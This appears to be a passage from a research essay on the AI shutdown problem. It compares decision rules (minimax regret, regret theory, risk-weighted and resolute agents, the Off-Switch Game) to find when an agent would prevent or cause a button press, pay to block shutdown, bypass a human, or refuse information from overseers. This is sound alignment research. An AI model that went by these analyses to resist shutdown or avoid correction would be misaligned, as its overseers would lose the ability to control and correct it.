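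Prevent falls short by at most 1, when the project fails and another action would have led to shutdown. Leave falls short by 4 if the draw is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the project would have succeeded. Cause can also fall short by 4, so the agent chooses Prevent and is indifferent between Leave and Cause.

Now suppose Prevent is unavailable. Leave and Cause have different results only for draws between 0.6 and 0.9, where Leave falls short by at most 1 and Cause by as much as 4. The agent now strictly prefers Leave to Cause, so it violates Option Set Independence. Not everyone considers that a flaw, and Thorstad cites Amartya Sen's 1993 challenge to the condition.

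The choice at the button depends on the possible gain and the possible loss from staying on. The possible gain is the most by which staying on could turn out better than shutdown, and the possible loss is the most by which it could turn out worse. In the running example, the possible gain is 4 and the possible loss is 1.

- The largest regret of Prevent is the possible loss, because Prevent differs from the other actions only when it keeps the agent running and they would not have.
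- The largest regret of Cause is the possible gain, for the opposite reason.
- The largest regret of Leave is whichever of the two is larger, because Leave can miss out on either.

The agent therefore chooses Prevent if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, and Cause if it is smaller. If shutdown is worth 3, for example, the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, so the agent chooses Cause. If the gain and loss are equal, the agent is indifferent among all three actions. It never strictly prefers Leave to both alternatives.

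When the only options are staying on and shutting down, the largest regrets are again the possible loss and the possible gain. So the agent chooses Prevent exactly when it would choose U over P. This matches the First Theorem's conclusion, even though the agent violates one of the theorem's conditions.

These choices do not depend on how likely the outcomes are. If the project had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the agent would still choose Prevent. If staying on also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −20, the possible loss would be 21 and the agent would choose Cause. Minimax regret also breaks the ties that usually leave a maximin agent without a preference, because a disaster that would happen whatever the agent did causes no regret. Breaking these ties makes the agent more useful but gives it a definite reason to interfere.

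### An option that the agent never takes

Thornley sees some promise in agents that violate Option Set Independence because they use a correction term like the one Soares and colleagues examined. Minimax regret violates the condition in a different way, and in principle it could also keep an agent from interfering with the shutdown button.

Suppose we add a bet as a fourth action. It brings 5 if the draw is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the project would fail, 6 if the draw is between 0.6 and 0.9 and the project would succeed, and −20 otherwise. The bet raises the largest regret of Prevent from 1 to 5, because Prevent brings 0 in a case where the bet brings 5. It also raises the largest regret of Cause from 4 to 5, while that of Leave stays at 4. The bet has a largest regret of 25. Adding the bet therefore switches the agent's choice from Prevent to Leave, even though the agent would never take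 the bet.

Nobody could offer such a bet in practice, because settling it would require knowing what the humans would have done if the agent had acted differently. A different extra option could just as easily push the agent toward Prevent or Cause. An agent that violates Option Set Independence is hard to predict unless its designers know everything it could do.

### Averaging over known chances

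So far, the agent has counted every possible draw as a state of nature and ignored their probabilities. Statisticians often apply minimax regret differently, averaging over known chances and considering regret only across the hypotheses they cannot assign probabilities to. This version is the regret counterpart of maxmin expected utility, and it needs no assumption about how a press under one action relates to a press under another.

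Suppose an agent knows the press probabilities but knows only that its project's chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.9. Staying on is then worth between 0.5 and 4.5, and shutdown is worth 2. If the chance of success is 0.9, Prevent is best because staying on is worth 2.5 more than shutdown. Leave has a regret of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and Cause has a regret of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. If the chance is 0.1, Cause is best because shutdown is worth 1.5 more than staying on. Leave has a regret of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, and Prevent has a regret of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The largest regrets are 0.75 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 1.25 for Cause, so an agent that minimizes its largest regret strictly prefers to leave the button alone.

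| Shutdown is worth | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.75 | Prevent |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | Leave |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Leave |
| 3.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Cause |

In general, let G be the most by which the value of staying on could exceed that of shutdown on any hypothesis, and L the most by which it could fall short. The largest regret is L(h − f) for Prevent, G(h − f) for Cause, and the larger of G(g − f) and L(h − g) for Leave. Leave is a compromise that avoids committing fully to an option that might prove wrong. In this example, the agent chooses Leave whenever shutdown is worth between about 1.64 and 3, whereas an expected utility maximizer that put the chance of success at 0.5 would be indifferent among the three only at 2.5.

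This is one of the more promising results for any rule considered so far, but it is fragile in two ways. First, an agent with more options may find a better compromise than Leave. If shutdown is worth 2.5, a nudge that raised the press probability from 0.6 to 0.65 would have a largest regret of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for Leave, so the agent would nudge. Second, the agent can lose this protection as it learns. If shutdown is worth 2 and the agent finds out that its chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.6, staying on is at least as good as shutdown on every hypothesis, so the agent chooses Prevent.

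### Regret theory

The other well-known rule uses probabilities. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell argued that expected utility theory seems to fail because it describes outcomes by money alone. A person who learns that another choice would have turned out better may feel a loss and be willing to give up some money to avoid that feeling. Loomes and Sugden independently developed a similar theory in *Regret theory* (1982).

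In regret theory, an agent compares two options at a time. A regret function ψ(x, y) measures how the agent feels about getting x when the other option would have brought y. It is positive if x is better, negative if x is worse, and ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). To compare X with Y, the agent multiplies the value of ψ in each state by that state's probability and adds the results. It prefers X if the sum is positive. If ψ is the difference between two utilities, this is expected utility theory. Regret matters when large differences count more than proportionally, for example when the agent squares each difference and keeps its sign.

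Such an agent can have preferences that run in a circle. Consider three options and three equally likely states:

| State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with B, option A is worse by 1 in state 1, worse by 2 in state 2 and better by 3 in state 3. Squaring these differences and keeping their signs gives −1, −4 and 9, which add up to 4, so the agent prefers A to B. The same three differences appear when it compares B with C and C with A, so it also prefers B to C and C to A. All three options give the same lottery, an equal chance of 0, 1 and 3, so these preferences do not fit a framework that ranks lotteries alone.

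In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden generalize their theory to choices among more than two actions. They show that a person with circular preferences between pairs of actions would not cycle endlessly or lose everything to a seller like the one in the car example.

No circle appears at the button. Take two actions with press probabilities p and q, with p lower. If the draw is below p, both lead to shutdown. If it is above q, both leave the agent running with the same project. In either case, their values are equal and ψ is zero. The actions differ only for draws between p and q, where the one with the lower press probability keeps the agent running and the other shuts it down. The sum for the comparison is therefore

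(q − p) × R,

where R is the average of ψ(value of staying on, value of shutdown). R is also the sum the agent gets when it compares U with P directly. If R is positive, it prefers the lower press probability in every pair, and if R is negative, the higher one. So it chooses Prevent exactly when it prefers U to P, and Cause exactly when it prefers P to U. With squared differences, R is 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 1 = 7.5 in the running example. The comparison of Prevent with Leave comes to 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, and that of Leave with Cause to 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25.

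Regret does change how likely the project must be to succeed for an agent to choose Prevent. An expected utility maximizer chooses Prevent if the chance of success is above 20 percent. The agent that squares differences needs a chance above only about 6 percent, because it would regret missing a success much more than a failure. The minimax regret agent that counts every draw as a state chooses Prevent at any chance above zero. If staying on risked a large loss instead of offering a large gain, both regret agents would choose Cause at a lower chance of loss than the expected utility maximizer would.

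### Transitive regret

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) prove in *Transitive regret* that if a regret-based agent's preferences are transitive, and so contain no cycles, the agent maximizes expected utility. Their definition of a regret-based agent is broader than regret theory's. The agent still compares results state by state, but it doesn't have to combine the regrets by multiplying each one by its probability and adding the products.

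For regret theory itself, the three-option example leads to a short proof. Replace 0, 1 and 3 with any values x, y and z. The comparisons of A with B, B with C and C with A all involve the same regrets, ψ(x, y), ψ(y, z) and ψ(z, x), each with probability one third. If their sum were positive or negative, the agent's preferences would form a circle. In a transitive agent, the sum must therefore be zero. Since ψ(z, x) = −ψ(x, z), we get

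ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z).

We can fix y at a reference value and define u(x) as ψ(x, y). Because ψ(y, z) = −u(z), the equation becomes ψ(x, z) = u(x) − u(z). Regret is then a difference in utility, and the agent maximizes expected utility.

The general theorem needs several conditions, which Bikhchandani and Segal had to clarify after publication. The first step of the published proof concludes that a transitive, continuous and regret-based agent is indifferent between any two options with the same distribution of results. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) shows that this step fails without Completeness. One of its counterexamples is an agent that finds no option at least as good as any other, or even as itself. Another is an agent that finds each option at least as good as itself but not as any other. Both satisfy Transitivity trivially, because neither ranks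 any two different options.

Bikhchandani and Segal reply in *Errata* that they had meant the theorem's other conditions to apply at that step too. The corrected theorem requires the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive, regret-based, continuous and monotonic. Continuity here means that if a weak preference holds as the distribution of one option's results approaches a limit, it also holds at the limit. Monotonicity means that the agent weakly prefers an option that is at least as good in every state, and strictly prefers it if it is also better in some state.

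The counterexamples are relevant because Thornley also wants to give up Completeness, but they do not provide a useful design. An agent with a preferential gap between every pair of different options would not prefer a successful project to a failed one, whereas Thornley's agents keep their preferences among runs of the same length.

An agent that compares regrets state by state and has complete, continuous and monotonic preferences either maximizes expected utility or violates Transitivity. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret violates Option Set Independence. So neither approach produces a new kind of agent that meets all the conditions of the First Theorem.

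Some agents in the broader class can still prefer Leave. The formula (q − p) × R multiplies regrets by their probabilities, but an agent could distort those probabilities. Suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of success. Compared with Leave, Prevent then has a 2 percent chance of being better by 4 and an 18 percent chance of being worse by 1. If the agent squares the differences and treats these chances as 0.5 and 10 percent, it gets 0.005 × 16 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.02, so it prefers Leave. Compared with Cause, Leave has a 3 percent chance of being better by 4 and a 27 percent chance of being worse by 1. If the agent treats these chances as 1 and 12 percent, it gets 0.01 × 16 − 0.12 × 1 = 0.04, so it again prefers Leave. These weights were chosen to produce this result, and slightly different ones would make the agent prefer to interfere.

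*Regret in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2018) gives a reason to take such agents seriously. It proposes a model in which regret can work differently for options that are close to each other than for options that are far apart. Prevent and Leave are close because they have the same result for 80 percent of draws, while staying on for certain and shutting down for certain are far apart. Such an agent might therefore be as hard to test as the cautious risk-weighted one.

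### If presses under different actions are independent

The single draw assumes that humans who press the button despite Prevent would also have pressed it under Leave. The agent might instead think that each action sets off its own chain of events, so that whether one action leads to a press is independent of whether another would have. Prevent could then lead to a press when Leave would not have.

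This changes the result for the version of minimax regret that ignores probabilities. Each action might lead to shutdown when another would have kept a successful project running, so each has a largest regret of 4, and the agent is indifferent among them. It strictly prefers Prevent only if Prevent rules out a press and the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, and it strictly prefers Cause only if Cause guarantees a press and the loss is larger. A tie doesn't require full independence. In the running example, any chance, however small, that trying to prevent a press would provoke one raises the largest regret of Prevent to 4.

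The tie offers little protection if the agent breaks it using probabilities. The chance of a regret of 4 is 9.2 percent under Prevent, 19.2 percent under Leave and 34.2 percent under Cause, so an agent that minimized this chance would choose Prevent. An agent that broke the tie by average regret would also choose Prevent. The average value of the best available result does not depend on the agent's action, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing expected utility.

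Regret theory gives the same answer as before. Suppose the humans would press the button with probability p under the first action, q under the second, and b under both. Then only the first action avoids a press with probability q − b, and only the second avoids one with probability p − b. The regrets in these two cases have opposite signs, so the comparison is (q − b) × R − (p − b) × R, which is again (q − p) × R. The agent's choice therefore does not depend on how the presses under the two actions are related, as long as they are independent of whether the project would succeed.

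Independence also leads to an exception to the theorem about transitive regret. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, consider a gambler who chooses roulette over craps and loses. The gambler is more likely to regret not playing craps than to regret missing a particular roll of dice they never saw, so they compare their result with the whole lottery they turned down. An agent that feels regret in this way can have transitive preferences without maximizing expected utility.

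Bikhchandani and Segal show that if the agent also multiplies each regret by its probability and adds the results, its preferences satisfy betweenness, and that every betweenness rule can be written in this form. One example is the weighted-utility agent with weights 3, 2 and 1, which values Leave at 1.10. Subtracting 1.10 from the utility of each possible result of Prevent and multiplying by that result's weight gives 3.9 for success, −0.2 for shutdown and −3.3 for failure. The average is 0.3 × 3.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 3.3 = 0.10, which is positive, so the agent prefers Prevent, just as it did when we compared the weighted utilities directly. This regret-based agent does not maximize expected utility, but the weakened First Theorem covers it, and it still interferes as predicted.

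Transitive agents can also combine this kind of regret in other ways. Bikhchandani and Segal give rank-dependent rules as one example, so the cautious risk-weighted agent that pressed its own button while preferring to stay on also counts as a regret-based agent.

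## Paying, planning ahead and deferring to a human

The comparisons so far mostly assume that interfering with the button uses no resources and that the agent makes no further decisions. Real agents use resources when they act, make later choices and sometimes wait for a human to decide. Under these conditions, two agents can have the same attitude to risk and yet one tries to get the button pressed while the other tries to prevent it.

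### Paying for a lower chance of a press

The Third Theorem compares trajectories that are certain to occur, but an attempt to block a button can fail. We can add probabilities to Thornley's figures of 50 and 101 facts. If the agent chooses Leave, it discovers 50 facts at the first step and, unless the humans press the button (probability 0.9), 101 more at the second. If it chooses Prevent, it spends the first step on the button and discovers nothing, then discovers 101 facts at the second step unless the humans press the button anyway. The agent values facts equally at both steps.

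Suppose Prevent leaves a 0.3 chance of a press. An expected utility maximizer values Prevent at 0.7 × 101 = 70.7 and Leave at 50 + 0.1 × 101 = 60.1, so it gives up the 50 facts. A risk-weighted agent with r(x) = x² values Prevent at 0.49 × 101 = 49.5 and Leave at 50 + 0.01 × 101 = 51.0, so it keeps them. A maximin agent also keeps them, because the worst outcome is 0 facts under Prevent and 50 under Leave. If Prevent is certain to work, all three agents value it at 101 and give up the 50 facts.

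We can also ask how many facts at the first step each agent would give up:

| Rule | Value of Leave | Value of Prevent (0.3 chance of a press) | Most it would give up for that | Most it would give up if Prevent is certain to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 60.1 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 90.9 |
| Disappointment aversion, β = 1 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 95.7 |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = x² | 51.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 99.99 |
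| Maximin | 50 | 0 | 0 | 101 |

The order in the last column reverses the order in the column before it. A cautious agent pays less than an expected utility maximizer for a method that might fail and more for one that can't. It gives little weight to the 10 percent chance that the humans would have left the button alone, so it has less reason to keep its early facts once it has a sure way to continue.

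With the cost, dominance no longer settles the choice as it did in the earlier fact-finding example. Here Leave guarantees 50 facts, and Prevent guarantees none unless it is certain to work. The disappointment-averse agent satisfies betweenness, but the weakened First Theorem doesn't cover it either, because paying changes what the agent has both when the button is pressed and when it isn't.

For minimax regret, suppose we count every draw as a state and use the single draw from the regret section. Prevent then falls short of Leave by at most the number of facts given up, and Leave falls short of Prevent by at most 101 minus that number. The agent therefore chooses Prevent whenever doing so means giving up fewer than 50.5 facts, however reliable Prevent is.

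Thornley doubts that designers can always make interference require giving up more than a patient agent would accept. For cautious agents, designers could also try to make interference unreliable, for example by giving several people separate buttons. In this example, the expected utility maximizer will no longer give up 50 facts once Prevent leaves more than about a 40 percent chance of a press. The threshold is about 29 percent for the risk-weighted agent, and the maximin agent refuses if there is any chance of a press. But a capable agent may find a method that always works, and the cautious agents would give up the most for it.

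### The premium on certainty

A simpler case isolates the effect. Let staying on be worth 100 for certain and shutdown 0. At press probability p, the risk-weighted agent's prospects are worth 100 × (1 − p)², while an expected utility maximizer's are worth 100 × (1 − p). A cut of 0.1 in the press probability is then worth the following:

| Cut in the press probability | Expected utility | r(x) = x² | r(x) = √x | Maximin |
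|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.9 to 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| From 0.55 to 0.45 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| From 0.1 to 0 | 10 | 19 | 5.1 | 100 |

The cautious agent will give up extra for certainty, as people do in the first Allais choice when they turn down a gamble with a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. It will therefore sacrifice most to prevent a button press when the operators are least likely to press, because it can then remove the last bit of risk. If the operators become alarmed and a press becomes likely, the agent has little reason to make sacrifices for a small reduction in that risk, which helps the operators because that is when they most need the button to work.

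The maximin agent would pay the same amount, up to 100, to remove any risk of a press, even a one-in-a-billion chance. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes a milder case for agents that violate Continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some bad outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.1 percent or less. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation because the agent is not guaranteed a loss and might be getting something it values for its penny.

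The premium also makes single payments a poor guide to what an agent will do over time. Suppose the humans are certain to press, and the cautious agent can buy up to ten cuts of 0.1 in the probability of a press, each at a price of 8 that it pays whatever happens. The first cut is worth only 1 to the agent, so it buys none if it considers each cut alone. But all ten are worth 100 and cost 80, so it buys them all if it plans the whole series.

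### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Planning is harder when the agent learns something between its choices. For an expected utility maximizer, Independence ensures that the plan that looks best beforehand still looks best when it is time to act. An agent that violates Independence may by then prefer a different plan.

Suppose a risk-weighted agent with r(x) = x² faces a 0.5 chance that humans will press the shutdown button. Shutdown is worth 5. If the humans don't press the button, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 3 and a gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

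Before the agent knows whether the humans will press the button, it can compare two plans. If it plans to take the sure 3, it is certain of at least 3 and has an even chance of 2 more, so the plan is worth 3 + 0.5² × 2 = 3.5. If it plans to gamble, its total chance of getting 5 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, so the plan is worth 0.875² × 5 = 3.83, which is better. But once the agent knows the humans have not pressed the button, the gamble is worth only 0.75² × 5 = 2.81, so it prefers the sure 3.

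Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling this conflict:

- A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that it will carry it out. It plans to gamble, then changes its mind and takes the 3.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later prefer and treats any plan it would abandon as unavailable. It expects to take the 3, so it values its situation at 3.5.
- A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best now and sticks to it. It gambles, and its situation is worth 3.83.

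The naive agent can lose money whether or not the humans press the button. Suppose its default is the sure 3. It would pay 0.3 beforehand to switch to the gamble, since 3.83 − 0.3 is more than 3.5. If the humans don't press, it would pay another 0.1 to switch back, since 3 − 0.1 is more than 2.81. It ends up with 4.7 after a press and 2.6 otherwise, when it could have had 5 and 3 by not trading. A sophisticated agent foresees the second trade and refuses the first, and a resolute agent refuses the second.

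Some people expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility because they think any other system could be exploited by a series of trades like this. Bales rejects that argument as it stands, because exploitation arguments exist for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but not for Continuity. The example also suggests that an agent could avoid some of these trades by planning better, without changing its attitude to risk. The sophisticated agent would still give up as much as 0.33 for a device that forced it to gamble later.

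Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. Machina (1989) reaches a similar result by a different route in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. On his view, a risk that an agent has borne can still matter to it after the danger has passed. In the example, the agent would judge the gamble as part of the whole prospect it faced at the start, including the press that didn't happen. It would then still prefer to gamble, without having to override its preferences. Buchak's theory is usually combined with sophisticated choice.

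### What Backward Induction allows

Thornley's Backward Induction condition fits the sophisticated agent best, because that agent correctly predicts its next choice and judges its present actions accordingly. The naive and resolute agents are harder to classify. A naive agent also judges its actions by a prediction, but its prediction is false. It arguably still meets the condition, because Thornley's wording doesn't say the prediction must be correct and his lotteries represent the agent's own beliefs. A resolute agent correctly predicts that it will follow its plan, but it breaks the separate assumption that an agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one. When it gambles, it picks an option that is below the sure 3 in its risk-weighted ranking.

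An agent of Machina's kind might fit the framework without breaking that assumption. Thornley points out that Backward Induction allows an agent to consider its past, because trajectories include past states and actions. The agent could therefore prefer the gamble after one history and the sure 3 after another, but it would no longer rank lotteries by the plain risk-weighted formula.

In the example, the plan to gamble is better beforehand only if the probability of a press is above 1/9. If Prevent lowered it to 0.1, a resolute agent would plan to take the sure 3 instead. Its choice after the humans leave the button alone would then depend on whether it had tried to prevent a press, which the definition of a shutdown-influencing state excludes.

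### How planning changes the choice at the button

In the example, shutdown is worth more than the sure 3 and at least as much as the gamble's best outcome, so all three agents would choose Cause if it required no sacrifice. A small change makes them disagree. Suppose shutdown is worth 3.6 and, if the agent stays on, there is a 50% chance that the project finishes by itself, which is worth 5. Otherwise the agent chooses between the same sure 3 and the same gamble.

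Staying on is then worth 3.5 to the sophisticated agent, which knows that it will take the 3. It is worth 3.83 to the resolute agent, which will gamble. So one prefers shutdown and the other prefers to stay on, although both have the same utilities, the same probabilities and the same risk function. With press probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they act accordingly:

| Agent | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
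|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 3.465 | 3.425 | 3.545 | Cause |
| Resolute | 3.704 | 3.432 | 3.545 | Prevent |

A naive agent expects to gamble, so it also chooses Prevent, although it would later take the 3. Even developers who knew everything about the agent's attitude to risk would not know which way it would influence the button.

None of the three strictly prefers Leave to both alternatives. For a fixed plan, this follows from the earlier proof that a cautious risk-weighted agent's value is convex in the press probability. A resolute agent can pick the best plan for each press probability, so its value is the maximum of several convex functions and is therefore also convex.

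### The Off-Switch Game

An agent might leave its off switch alone because the human's decision is useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims at whatever is good for its human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can carry out the action at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can tell the human what it intends and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

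If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob waits, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so waiting has an expected value of 18.

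The First Theorem doesn't apply to this game because Alice's decision carries information. The theorem concerns shutdown-influencing states, where staying on is the same lottery whichever action the agent chooses. In this game, staying on is worth 10 on average if Rob bypasses Alice and 30 if she has approved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human instead decides at random, waiting is just a mixture of acting and switching off, so an expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers it to both.

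The result that waiting for the human is best does not depend much on the agent maximizing expected utility. If the human is certain to decide correctly, an agent that waits gets the action's value when that is positive and 0 when it is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than acting when the value is negative and better than switching off when it is positive. This means waiting dominates both, so any decision rule that strictly respects dominance selects it.

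| Rule | Book at once | Switch off | Wait for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = x² | −6.7 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Maximin | −40 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin agent respects dominance only weakly, so it is indifferent between waiting and switching itself off, but it won't bypass Alice. An agent that minimizes its largest regret waits, because waiting always gives the best available result. An agent with a set of probability distributions finds waiting at least as good as the alternatives under every distribution. The exceptions are rules that violate dominance, such as the weighted-utility rule with an unusually large weight on a middling outcome.

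This result is much better than any rule produced for Thornley's button, but it requires the stronger assumption that the robot already wants what is good for the human. Thornley looks for a shutdown button that would still work if developers failed to give the agent the right goals.

### When the human can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize that deferring is sometimes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model, the robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain what the human wants, and less reason when the human is more prone to error. A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational.

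Neth shows that even a small chance of a wrong answer can lead Rob to act without asking. Suppose Rob is more confident, and the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Waiting is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 percent. Alice's answer can be wrong even when the connection is good, because people sometimes lie about what they want, including to themselves.

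In that example, Rob maximizes expected utility. A cautious Rob would be slightly more willing to wait. With r(x) = x², booking at once is worth 23.3, and waiting is worth more as long as ε is below about 2.0 percent. The cautious agent gives extra weight to bookings Alice would dislike, and her veto removes most of them. A maximin agent would switch itself off at any positive ε, since both booking and waiting could then bring −10.

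Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for Rob not to defer when Alice's refusal is probably a mistake, but only if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. The game was meant to make Rob safe without requiring anyone to write down Alice's preferences correctly. If her answers can mislead, the designers have to give Rob the right initial beliefs about those preferences instead, which is presumably just as hard as writing them down.

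### Refusing free information

In Neth's hotel example, waiting means doing whatever Alice says. If Rob could instead hear her answer and then decide for himself, hearing it would never leave him worse off in expectation. At ε = 0.02, he would book regardless of her answer and expect 40, whereas following her answer is worth about 39.7. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximizer that is certain to update its probabilities correctly never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses.

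Neth also argues that an AI system might not meet Good's assumptions. He mentions risk-weighted agents, other agents that violate Independence, agents with imprecise probabilities, and agents that are not certain they will update correctly. The last group could include expected utility maximizers, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. If an agent has any chance of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it does best to refuse information. Neth does not work through an example with a risk-weighted agent.

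Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, does. An agent with r(x) = x² chooses between two options whose results depend on which of three situations it is in:

| Situation | Probability | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Before choosing, the agent can find out for free whether it is in situation 3. We can think of this as asking a human whether the task matters at all. The answer is always true, but it doesn't distinguish situation 1 from situation 2.

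1. Without asking, the agent values A at (1/2)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 = 0.28 and B at −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 = 0.14. It chooses A.
2. If it asks and learns that it is not in situation 3, the probabilities of the first two situations become 1/3 and 2/3. A is now worth 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 1.11 and B is worth −1 + (2/3)² × 5 = 1.22. It chooses B.
3. If it learns that it is in situation 3, it gets 0 either way.

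Asking therefore leads to the same results as choosing B from the start, which the agent values at 0.14, while not asking is worth 0.28. A sophisticated agent foresees this and refuses to ask, and it would give up as much as 0.14 in value to avoid hearing the answer. An expected utility maximizer prefers B with or without the answer, so it has no reason to avoid the answer.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which can be true and still lead to a choice that turns out worse. In situation 1, the answer makes the agent switch from an option worth 2 to one worth −1. For a cautious agent, the possible gain in situation 2 may not make up for that loss.

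Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that the problem affects any sophisticated agent that makes the Allais choices. Suppose such an agent could learn whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the two Allais choices become identical, so the agent must change its mind in at least one of them, and in that choice it would rather not know. The weighted-utility agent from the section on betweenness has this problem. Without the information, it takes the chance of five million in the second choice. If it learned that its ticket was among the first eleven, it would value one million at 85 and the gamble at about 77, and would switch to the million. An agent can therefore satisfy betweenness, and so act predictably at the shutdown button, and still have a reason to avoid information.

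Campbell-Moore and Salow also argue that a cautious agent could have reason to avoid evidence even if it cared only about having accurate beliefs. If they are right, developers could not fix the problem just by making the agent want to know what its human prefers.

Good's result also fails for agents with imprecise probabilities, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*, although much depends on how such agents handle a series of choices. Suppose a maxmin expected utility agent can take an action that brings 3 if a fair coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, so the action is worth 1. A human offers to tell the agent whether "the coin landed heads" and some other claim are either both true or both false, and the agent has no idea how likely the other claim is. Whichever answer it gets, its probabilities for heads then range from 0 to 1. The action's worst expected value falls to −1, so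 the agent does nothing, which is worth 0. By the standards it has before hearing the answer, it does better to act without listening.

This does not contradict the result about waiting for a human who is always right. In that result, the human decides whether the action goes ahead, and the human's decision is never worse than the robot's own. In Ye's case, the human's answer leaves some uncertainty, and the agent then chooses for itself. The agent fully trusts the answer but avoids the human because it disagrees in advance with how it would react to the answer.

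An agent that chooses resolutely, meaning it is certain to follow the plan that was best beforehand, has no reason to refuse free evidence. Ye argues that such evidence only adds to the plans an agent can make. Someone who checks a weather forecast can still bring an umbrella whatever it predicts, but can also decide to bring one only if it predicts rain. A resolute agent is therefore never worse off for getting the evidence. In Ye's example, it would ask the question, learn that the task matters and choose A anyway. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this solution somewhat trivial. It also has a drawback for a human overseer, because the agent is willing to hear the answer but acts as it would have without it.
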